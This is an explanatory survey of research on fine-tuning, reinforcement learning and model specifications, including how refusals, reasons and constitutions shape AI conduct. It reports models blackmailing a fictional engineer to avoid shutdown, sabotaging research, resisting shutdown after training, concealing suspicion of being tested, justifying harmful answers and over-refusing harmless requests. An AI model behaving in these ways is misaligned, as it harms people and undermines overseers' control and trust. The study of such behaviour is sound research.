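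If the model learns a procedure, the procedure should carry over to other subjects. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-14B-Base was trained on 20,000 long Countdown traces, which contain a lot of trial and error but almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Its AIME score rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 53.0%. Training on tidy solutions to 20,000 mathematics problems raised the AIME score only to 17.0%. However, the long traces also gave the model far more text to train on, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the procedure. A weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained almost nothing in mathematics from Countdown.

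### Matching the teacher to the learner

A trace that helps a strong model can teach a weak one poorly. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long, exploratory traces with short ones, both from teachers with 32 billion parameters. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows how much each choice changed the average score on five mathematics tests, in percentage points.

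| Student | Long traces minus short | Large teacher minus small |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did worse with long traces than with short ones. The size of the teacher mattered less, and only the three smallest students learned more from the small teacher, mostly by a narrow margin. Missing knowledge may explain part of the problem, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics lost much less from long traces than the general model of the same size. Mixing long and short traces helped. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9% with one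 long trace to every four short ones, compared with 43.4% with short traces alone. *MiCoTA* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same gap with mid-sized teachers and medium-length traces.

These students saw the data only twice, and long traces take longer to learn. But when Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models for eight passes over the same long traces, the 1.7-billion-parameter model still gained little or got worse. It kept writing very long responses, as if it had learned the length of the traces but not the method.

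Students can also learn different amounts from teachers of similar ability. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. Students trained on the DeepSeek traces reached a much lower training loss but did worse on reasoning tests, so a student can predict a teacher's text well without learning much from it. Filtering out the traces that branched most often raised the average score on five tests by 3.6 points.

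These results differ from the human expertise reversal, in which extra guidance hurts knowledgeable people. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student gained more from the long traces than any smaller one. A closer parallel appears when worked examples are given in the prompt rather than used for training. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models solved problems similar to the question being asked. One example lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The models often treated the new question as the old one and copied steps that did not apply. Some of them had learned to reason from traces by the same teacher that wrote the examples, so the same kind of text helped in training but hurt in the prompt.

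### Traces the learner writes itself

One way to get traces that suit a learner is to have the learner write them. Zelikman and colleagues did this in 2022 with STaR ("self-taught reasoner"). The model attempts each problem in writing, the developer keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer, and the model trains on those before trying again. When the model fails a problem, the developer gives it the correct answer as a hint, and it writes steps that lead to that answer. The developer then adds those steps to the training set without the hint, an idea also used in self-distillation.

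Keeping only the correct attempts makes this kind of SFT almost the same as RL. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average update from the retained traces then points in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{(r,a)\sim p_\theta}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(r,a\mid x)\big]$$

which is the RL update with a baseline of zero. Wrong attempts contribute nothing, whereas RL with a positive baseline makes them less probable. The hinted traces are an exception, since the model did not write them from the problem alone.

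A solution can reach the correct answer through incorrect steps. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, and checking only the answer would not catch the mistake. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which selecting reasoning traces for the relevance and coherence of their steps worked better than checking answers alone. They also describe newer methods that train a model on its own correct traces and have it rewrite its failed ones using a reference answer. These methods are mainly meant to avoid the damage that unfamiliar text can do to a model's existing abilities.

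The obvious human comparison is self-explanation, in which learners explain each step of a worked example to themselves. It matches only the hinted part of STaR, where the model is given the answer and has to supply the reasons. The rest of STaR is practice with an answer key, which most questions of conduct don't have. Even among human learners, worked examples helped less when they came with prompts for self-explanation, in the studies that Barbieri and colleagues pooled.

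### Whether imitation memorises

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against worked examples for models in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, then tested it with one rule changed in each. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model gave directions such as "north" in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The researchers started from a checkpoint that had already been through some SFT, then trained one copy with RL and another with more SFT, using equal amounts of computation.

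| Test with the changed rule | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card game figures are the percentage of games solved, and the navigation figures are the percentage of correct steps. SFT also did worse than RL when the pictures changed but the rules stayed the same. Training with RL on black suits only raised the score on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while training with SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

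The title overstates some of these results. RL's gains in the card game with changed rules were only 3 to 3.5 points, and they depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. The gain rose from 0.48 points with one round of checking to 5.99 with ten. RL also needed SFT first, because the base model's output was so rambling that the reward function had nothing to score. But after too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rule.

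Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause, using the card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In one Sokoban test, they instructed the model to answer with numbers for the four directions but accepted only the original words, "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model succeeded about as often as on the original task, which showed that it could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instruction. The instruction's wording had never varied in training, so ignoring it had never increased the loss.

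To fix this, Lin, Sang and colleagues replaced the four direction words with random ones in every training example and stated the new words' meanings in the prompt. The models then followed unseen instructions far better and still did well on the original task. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped with larger grids, extra boxes and a fifth card. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on these tasks. However, the reasoning came from a model trained with RL on the same tasks, so the SFT models were partly copying behaviour learned through RL.

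The fixed prompt also cannot fully explain the collapse, since RL in the original experiment trained on a single rule too and did not collapse. RL may be more robust because it trains a model on its own outputs, which tends to keep the model closer to where it started. Lin and colleagues also tried keeping the SFT model close to the base model, which helped with new instructions, but less than varying the prompt did.

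Ren and colleagues attribute some of the reported failures to short training. After one pass over 20,480 long mathematics traces, Qwen3-14B-Base improved a lot in mathematics but little elsewhere, and it got worse at following instructions. With eight passes, many of the scores outside mathematics fell at first and then rose above their starting point. Programming went from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. With updates fixed at 640, repeating a small set of traces worked better than using a larger set once. Eight passes over 2,500 traces gave 61.7% on the AIME, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000.

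The quality of the examples also mattered. Training on short human-written solutions of uneven quality to the same mathematics problems cut the programming score to 20.4%. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow SFT's generalization gap with RL in models that handle images.

These results show that imitation can transfer to new subjects, but they don't show whether a model will obey a changed rule. Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL on the same problems, with the same number of updates, and SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests. But the total computation differed, and the SFT traces came from a larger model, which RL didn't use. The slogan that SFT memorises is too strong as a general claim, but it describes SFT quite well when every demonstration shares a feature that will later vary.

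Developers rarely have to choose between SFT and RL. Yu and colleagues report that some methods for blending the two had seemed better than running one after the other only because of bugs in the training software. With the bugs fixed, plain SFT followed by RL did best. In a study of models that handle images, however, the initial SFT helped weak base models but could harm strong ones. This is the closest parallel in model training to expertise reversal in humans.

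The transfer can also affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. After training on the long mathematics traces, all three models that Ren and colleagues tested complied with harmful requests much more often. Training on only the tidy solutions to the same problems increased compliance much less. Before training, the models often refused such requests briefly. Afterwards, they tended to start with a warning, justify helping with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details. Such justifications appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training on tidy solutions and 67.3% after training on long traces. Ren and colleagues suspect that the traces taught a general habit of working around obstacles, and that refusal became one of those obstacles.

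## Reasons attached to demonstrations of good conduct

Suppose a company trains two copies of a model to run its help desk. Both datasets contain the same thousand requests to open someone else's email account, and the assistant refuses each one. Only the second dataset includes the reason, which is that the account's owner has not agreed. After training, one customer asks to open someone else's account and has the owner's signed consent, and another asks for a colleague's payslip. A model that had learned "never touch email accounts" would refuse the first customer and help the second. If attaching reasons to demonstrations works, the model trained with reasons should make these mistakes less often.

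The loss on the refusal itself is the same for both datasets. The added reason can change what the model does only through shared weights, as with an explanation that comes after its label.

### Refusals with and without a reason

Kim and Kim (2026) ran a version of this experiment on small pretrained models in *Refuse without Refusal*. They fine-tuned each model on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The responses to the harmful requests had three versions: a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", the same refusal followed by a reason, and the reason alone. The tests included jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a refusal, and harmless requests that sound harmful, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" The table shows how often the models complied.

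| Model | Training responses | Jailbreak-style tests | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal only | 25% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal, then reason | 21% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reason only | 20% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal only | 27% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal, then reason | 16% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | Reason only | 15% | 76% |

Adding a reason to the refusal made both models harder to jailbreak, and the effect was much larger for Mistral than for Llama. It did not help either model recognise harmless requests, and Llama got somewhat worse at it. A help desk model with the same pattern would be better at refusing a spouse who posed as the owner, but it would still turn away the real owner.

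Kim and Kim attribute the false refusals to the fixed opening. When every harmful request gets the same first sentence, the model can produce that sentence in response to one alarming word, before it gets to the reason. Adding the stock refusal only to training examples that contained the word "shoot" cut compliance with harmless "shoot" requests from 88% to 72%. A friendly opening also lowered compliance. With "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, Llama complied with 45% of the harmless requests, compared with 65% for the reason alone. Moving the refusal to the end of the response raised compliance from 40% to 56%.

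The content of the reasons also mattered. Some reasons were specific to the request ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), while others were generic ("Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal"). Models trained on the specific reasons complied with more of the harmless requests (75% versus 63% for Llama and 84% versus 75% for Mistral), but also with slightly more of the plainly harmful ones. Comparing specific with generic reasons is close to the control with shuffled reasons, because the generic version keeps the tone and most of the words but loosens the link between the case and the principle.

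### Thousands of temptations resisted

A model that acts as an agent, reading email and using software on someone's behalf, can misbehave in more ways than by answering a harmful question. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in tests set at a fictional company, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Tests like this are called honeypot evaluations because they give the model both an opportunity and a motive to misbehave.

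Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its Claude models. They concluded that it arose mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. Most of their experiments on demonstrations used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Before further training, its average rate of misbehaviour was 22% across three honeypots, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

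They first tried training on situations much like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios that gave an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the assistant inspects damaged fishing boats and is about to be compared with a rival AI system, and staff suggest by email that it sabotage the rival. The researchers sampled responses, used a language model to discard any in which the assistant chose the unethical option, and fine-tuned on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens. The rate fell only to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right conduct. Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, which scores responses by how much people would like them, worked even less well.

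The researchers then changed how they sampled the responses by adding an instruction to the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The most effective version described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, opposes deception, objects openly to unjust rules and leaves the final decision to humans. The researchers again discarded the transcripts with misconduct, and they removed the added instruction before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation more, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. The pattern held when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts. With about 85 million tokens of such data, the rate fell to about 1%.

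Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the assistant shows the user. In all of these datasets, they turned off extended thinking, the private working that some models write before they answer.

The datasets differ by less than "with reasons" versus "without reasons", because even a sample response written without the added instruction gives a reason. In it, the boat inspector calls safety an ethical imperative and rejects sabotage as compromising its integrity. In a sample written with the instruction, an assistant that could falsify performance data goes through its obligations one by one. It notes that the change would falsify records, calls the metric it is judged by inadequate, and decides to raise the problem through proper channels. So the fall from 15% to 3% came from fuller ethical reasoning, along with whatever else the instruction changed.

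### Advice on someone else's dilemma

The imitation honeypots were very close to the test, so Kutasov and colleagues built a second dataset, called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude produced the data in six steps, working from its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave.

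1. Claude divides the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. It invents scenarios in which a user wants help with a hard problem of moderately high stakes.
3. It drafts the user's message and a system prompt.
4. It reviews the draft and rewrites it, for instance to make the message sound more like a real person.
5. It writes a first response, with an added instruction that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
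6. A new instance of Claude reads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks about a rule that requires human approval before automated defences affect more than 10% of the network. Attacks are moving faster than people can approve responses, so the architect wants to know whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to name a number, because the choice depends on details of the grid and belongs to the people responsible for it. It asks why an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019. It also suggests letting software take small, reversible steps immediately while people approve the serious ones.

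Nothing in this conversation resembles an AI system blackmailing an engineer, but a model trained on 3 million tokens of such advice did as well on the honeypots as one trained on 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, fuller ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
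| Honeypots, fuller ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice, prompts not rewritten (no step 4) | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice, responses not rewritten (no step 6) | – | 19% |

The model trained on advice also did better than both honeypot-trained models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct.

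Samples of the models' reasoning in the blackmail scenario suggest how the advice carried over. Models that chose blackmail often called it an ethical grey area and then appealed to the goal in their instructions. After training on difficult advice, the model listed five options, rejected blackmail as coercive, and accepted the shutdown because the company had decided on it through a legitimate process. It weighed its own case much as the assistant in the training data weighs a user's. The researchers picked these samples as illustrations, so they can't show how common this reasoning was.

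### Other explanations for the gain

Kutasov and colleagues conclude from these results that the reasons matter more than the actions. They have shown that the content of the responses matters a great deal, since leaving out step 6 brought the rate back to 19% without changing the situations. It is less certain that the reasons are the part of the content that matters.

The rewritten responses may have been better overall, since Claude was told to bring each one as close to the constitution as possible. That could mean changing the recommendation, the tone or the accuracy of the advice as well as its reasons. The first drafts very likely gave reasons too, because advice usually does and Claude had written them under an instruction to follow the constitution. If so, reasons of ordinary quality had almost no effect. General quality doesn't fully explain the result either, since selecting with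 the preference model made the honeypot data less effective. But Kutasov and colleagues believe the preference model's scores were a poor measure of good conduct in such scenarios, so this failure is weak evidence about quality as a careful reader would judge it.

Another possibility is that the model learned a character. An assistant that explains its scruples at length comes across as conscientious, and training may strengthen that persona in every situation, whatever the explanations contain. Some evidence suggests that persona matters. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one honeypot when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour by training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems.

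Work on other models fits this account. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to follow single values drawn from Anthropic's constitution, then measured how far each model's adherence to 66 values had shifted. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). The best predictors, which came from the network's internal activity on text that followed or violated each value, reached a correlation of 0.45. The effects of training on one value therefore seem to spread to others according to how the model represents ways of behaving, which the wording of the values captures poorly. But a correlation of 0.45 leaves much of the pattern unexplained, and the experiment did not vary whether the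 training text gave reasons.

It is also hard to tell whether reasons teach a model a persona or teach it which features of a case matter, because the reasons people give partly reveal their character. Shuffling the reasons between cases could help distinguish the two. If the model only picks up a conscientious character, equally scrupulous reasons taken from other cases should work about as well, but they should work badly if it learns which features matter.

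Variety is easier to assess. Step 4 was meant partly to remove recurring patterns in the prompts, and leaving it out raised the rate only to 2%, within the margin of error. The rewriting in step 6 did not change the prompts, so more varied situations cannot explain its effect, although more varied responses might. Variety did help in a separate RL experiment, in which the researchers kept the users' harmful requests unchanged but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Scores on the honeypots then improved faster.

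Finally, the model may have become better at spotting a test. Training on imitation honeypots could easily teach this, whereas training on advice to a power company gives little practice at it. Anthropic also pretrained Claude Sonnet 4 before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the model could not have read about it. But the model might still have become more suspicious of dramatic situations, and Kutasov and colleagues don't report how often their experimental models suspected a test.

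Evidence from released models doesn't settle this. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5, although only Sonnet 4.5 had trained on prompts resembling honeypots, but the two models differed in many other ways. Counting such remarks can also miss cases. An audit of the later Claude Opus 4.6, described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, found that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated and didn't say so. Good scores on the original honeypots aren't conclusive either, since a later follow-up from Anthropic found more concerning behaviour in newly written simulations.

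### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trained Claude on the same responses with and without their reasons. The fuller responses to the honeypots were new samples, and the rewriting in step 6 could change everything about a response. A direct test would keep each recommendation in the finished advice and replace its reasons with neutral text or reasons from other dilemmas.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried something like this on a small scale. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 150 arithmetic and algebra problems whose solutions ended with the answer in a box. The aim was to get the model to box its answers to every kind of question, including requests for gift ideas. With the solutions alone, it boxed 10.3% of answers outside mathematics. When each solution began with the sentence "I always put my final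 answer in" a box, the figure rose to 94.5%.

Stating the rule helped most, but comparing it only with the bare examples would greatly overstate its effect, because neutral sentences also helped. Replacing the rule with "This is one question from a larger set of problems" still produced 62.5%, and other neutral sentences produced between 21.5% and 44.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain why such sentences help.

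The sentence about boxes also states a rule without a reason. It probably worked because the model learned to write the sentence and then followed it. The model boxed its answers just as often (97.4%) when training counted all of the text except the boxes themselves.

Something similar may have happened with the imitation honeypots. In the sample with fuller reasoning, the assistant goes through its obligations before deciding what to do. Training on such text could teach a model to write out ethical considerations first, and having them in its context would then influence its action. This habit would be useful, but only when the model had room to write before acting. Testing the trained model with and without that room would show how much of the improvement depends on it.

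Two further experiments by de la Fuente and Conmy come closer to the comparison that is missing for Claude. In one, GPT-4.1 answered everyday questions involving animals, then rewrote each answer to emphasize the animal's welfare. A control version kept the same recommendation but gave practical reasons for it. For a question about whether to kill a harmless spider, both versions advise moving it outdoors, one because the spider may be able to suffer and the other because it saves cleaning up. After training on the welfare reasons, Qwen3.5-4B showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts.

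The recommendations matched, so the reasons must have caused the difference in scores. But the score measured how much concern for animals the responses expressed, and training on text that expresses such concern would raise it in any case. The score doesn't show whether the model also recommended different actions, which matters more for conduct.

The other experiment taught a model to argue against its own shutdown. Across 36 simulated conversations, models trained on the most explicit arguments for staying in operation resisted shutdown most. In one conversation, a model playing a university help desk assistant kept recommending its own continued use after the user repeatedly asked for only a short note about an incident. Reasons can evidently strengthen bad conduct as well as good. However, the control was weak because its responses still argued for keeping the system running, in less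 personal terms.

Who wrote the reasons also mattered in both experiments. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 produced stronger traits than the student model's own rewrites of the same answers, but they also lowered the student's scores on graduate-level science questions more. A developer who uses a stronger model's explanations may therefore get a model that behaves better but is somewhat less capable.

However, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found little difference between models trained on the same written rules with and without a reason for them.

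### Rewarding good conduct without supplying reasons

In the experiments with Claude, the developer supplied text for the model to imitate. RL supplies only a score, so it is a useful way to test how much the reasons are needed. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, ran such a test at OpenAI. They wrote descriptions of 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and of 12 domains, such as medicine, law and engineering. A language model turned these into realistic conversations that were hard to handle well, each with its own criteria for a good response. In one type of scenario, an engineer needs to install a risky firmware update, and a good response stages the work so that mistakes can be reversed.

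These conversations replaced 5% of an otherwise ordinary RL mixture. A baseline model was trained on the ordinary mixture alone with the same amount of computation. The model trained on beneficial traits scored better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

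In the most informative control, another copy of the model trained on the same 5% of data, but the grader scored its responses for general helpfulness and instruction following instead of beneficial traits. This copy did not improve significantly on any of a representative set of ten tests, while the copy rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. Meeting difficult situations in training was therefore not enough to produce the improvement, which depended on how the grader judged the responses.

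Jagadeesh and colleagues also restricted the beneficial data to health, and the resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although the new data contained no programming. Like the advice data for Claude, these conversations affected conduct in settings quite unlike them.

More frequent refusals and test recognition could also explain some of these gains. The model trained on all the traits refused 23.9% of the time on a set of alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. But when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused, it still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. To check for test recognition, they used 16 tests built from real users' conversations. The model did better on 14 of them, though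 by an average of only 3.6 points. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would be unlikely to produce this result, but the smaller gain means that test recognition may still have had some effect.

In both sets of results, the same difficult situations had little effect with one standard for a good response and a large effect with another. Claude received the better standard through the rewritten text, and OpenAI's model received it through the grader's criteria. Kutasov and colleagues say they have also used their prompts in RL with suitable rewards and seen similar effects.

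These results don't conflict, because good conduct can spread even when the training text doesn't explain it. Jagadeesh and colleagues gave their model no explanations to copy, and its conduct still improved widely. Similarly, the help desk trainee who never hears why a refusal was right can still work out the rule from enough approvals and corrections, provided that some customers have the owner's consent and some ask for things other than email. A well-chosen range of cases can partly substitute for an explanation. The 10,000 transcripts of correct conduct lacked that range, since they all showed an assistant resisting much the same kind of temptation.

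The RL experiment also included reasons. One of the rewarded traits, which the researchers call metacognitive transparency, is making assumptions, doubts and corrections visible to the reader. RL also reinforces all of a high-scoring response, so if a model explains why it would stage a firmware update and the response scores well, training reinforces the explanation along with the plan. Testing whether the explanations contributed would require a grader that scores only the recommended action and a copy of the model trained on responses that contain only that action.

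## Written rules and the reasons behind them

The most important step in making Anthropic's advice data was having Claude rewrite each answer with part of its constitution in view. The constitution is a model specification, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. The developer has to decide how much of the specification should be rules and how much reasons, and then how to train its content into the model's weights.

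### Four versions of one instruction

A help desk could give a new trainee any of these instructions about email accounts.

| Type of guidance | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Rule | Do not open another person's email account. |
| Rule with its reason | Do not open another person's email account, because the owner has not agreed to let anyone else read it. |
| More detailed rule | Do not open another person's email account for a spouse, colleague or manager. Open it if the owner has signed a consent form. Treat payslips in the same way. |
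| General value | Respect people's control over their own information. |

A trainee who follows the bare rule turns away the customer who has the owner's signed consent, and the rule doesn't cover the customer who wants a colleague's payslip. The reason settles both cases, because one owner has agreed and the other has not. The detailed rule also settles them, but only because its author anticipated them, and it doesn't cover a caller who wants a colleague's home address. The general value covers the address too, but the trainee must work out what respect requires when a manager is investigating a fraud, and two trainees may reach different answers.

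A trainee who knows the reason for a rule can also use it to justify an exception. Suppose a caller says that the account's owner is in hospital and would obviously agree. A trainee who knows only the rule will refuse, while one who knows that the rule is about consent may decide that likely consent is enough. Explicit rules leave less room for this kind of reasoning, and an outsider can more easily check whether the trainee followed them. But a trainee who doesn't know the rule's purpose might still bend it by deciding that resetting the password and handing it over doesn't count as opening the account.

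### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide

OpenAI's specification has leaned towards rules. The *Model Spec* (October 2025) gave every instruction a level of authority. Nobody could override the root rules, but a request could override guidelines implicitly. For example, asking for a realistic pirate lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI explained that its goals were "too broad to dictate specific actions" when they conflicted.

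OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for rules at greater length. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success can be judged objectively, but intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the public would have nothing definite to debate, and the model would decide for itself what to refuse. Rules also make behaviour more predictable when the model knows little about the user's situation.

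Some of OpenAI's rules only compensated for the weaknesses of earlier models. Under one rule, those models were supposed to show their working before answering hard calculations, which newer models learn to do through RL. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) that it had removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models.

OpenAI has since given values a larger place in its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current edition on 29 October 2026. Its stated purpose is to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI kept the ranking of instructions and dropped most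 of the detailed guidance on style. The German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added a section on human oversight, under which models should stay correctable and not evade monitoring or shutdown.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

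Anthropic puts more weight on reasons. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic distinguishes between having a model follow clear rules and cultivating judgment and values that the model can apply in context. An earlier version was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic said it changed its approach because it believes models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways to use good judgment in new situations. It concedes that specific rules and bright lines can make a model's actions more predictable.

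The constitution still contains rules. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Yuval Shany points to the constitution's hard constraints, ranked priorities and many examples of decisions. Since OpenAI's revision, the two companies differ mostly in how much they rely on each kind of guidance. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* names Claude as its primary audience, whereas OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its specification is mainly for people.

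Comparing the companies' models would not show which approach works better, because the models differ in too many other ways. Controlled experiments have to vary the text while keeping the rest of training the same.

### Principles in the grader's prompt

Anthropic's first method for using written principles kept them away from the model that was learning. In Constitutional AI, a second language model, the feedback model, has a principle in its prompt and judges the learner's responses against it. For a question $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$, it gives a probability $q$ that $A$ is better. A preference model then learns to assign scores $r$ that match these judgments:

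$$L=-q\log\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)-(1-q)\log\sigma\big(r(x,B)-r(x,A)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $q$ is 0.9, the loss is lowest when $A$ scores about 2.2 points more than $B$. RL then uses the score as the reward, so the principle reaches the learner only as a number.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study how detailed the principles need to be. Its specific principles targeted five traits: a stated desire for power, a stated desire for self-preservation, a stated desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on an identity of one's own. Its general principles were nine versions of "do what's best for humanity". One version was the question of which response someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

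The cleanest comparison used the same questions and responses and changed only the principles. At 175 billion parameters, the preference model trained on general principles came close to the one trained on specific principles for some traits. It did poorly on insistence on identity, preferring the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has little obvious connection to the good of humanity. On ordinary harmfulness, as judged by crowdworkers, the general principles did better than the specific ones.

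The general principles seemed to work for these traits only at 175 billion parameters, while a 52-billion-parameter model could learn some of the simpler traits from specific principles. This fits OpenAI's remark that explicit rules can make up for limited intelligence.

Most of these tests measured what a model prefers to say about itself, such as whether it agrees that it ought to shape politics and the economy to serve its goals. They did not give it a chance to act. The general principles also left a lot for the feedback model to decide. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a model's idea of "good for humanity" comes from its training data and may favour the perspectives most common there, a bias that is hard to detect before release. Kundu and colleagues raise a similar concern about leaving important moral questions to an opaque model. Their experiment compared general principles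 with specific ones and gave no reasons for either.

### Training a model to reason from the text

OpenAI's alternative gives the learner the rules themselves. In deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a model learns to recall the relevant policy and reason from it before answering. Training has these steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
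2. For each safety-related prompt $x$, it puts the relevant part of the specification, $s$, into the system prompt. The model writes a chain of thought $c$ that refers to the policy, followed by an answer $y$.
3. A reward model that can see the policies filters out poor responses.
4. OpenAI deletes $s$ from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them.
5. RL then improves the model's use of its chain of thought, with the same reward model scoring responses.

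The fourth step uses text that the model wrote with help and trains the model to produce it without help:

$$(c,y)\sim p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s,x),\qquad L=-\log p_\theta(c,y\mid x)$$

This is closely related to self-distillation. Because $s$ is missing from the context, the model can predict the policy references in $c$ only by storing some of the policy in its weights. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the learner never has to predict the wording of a principle.

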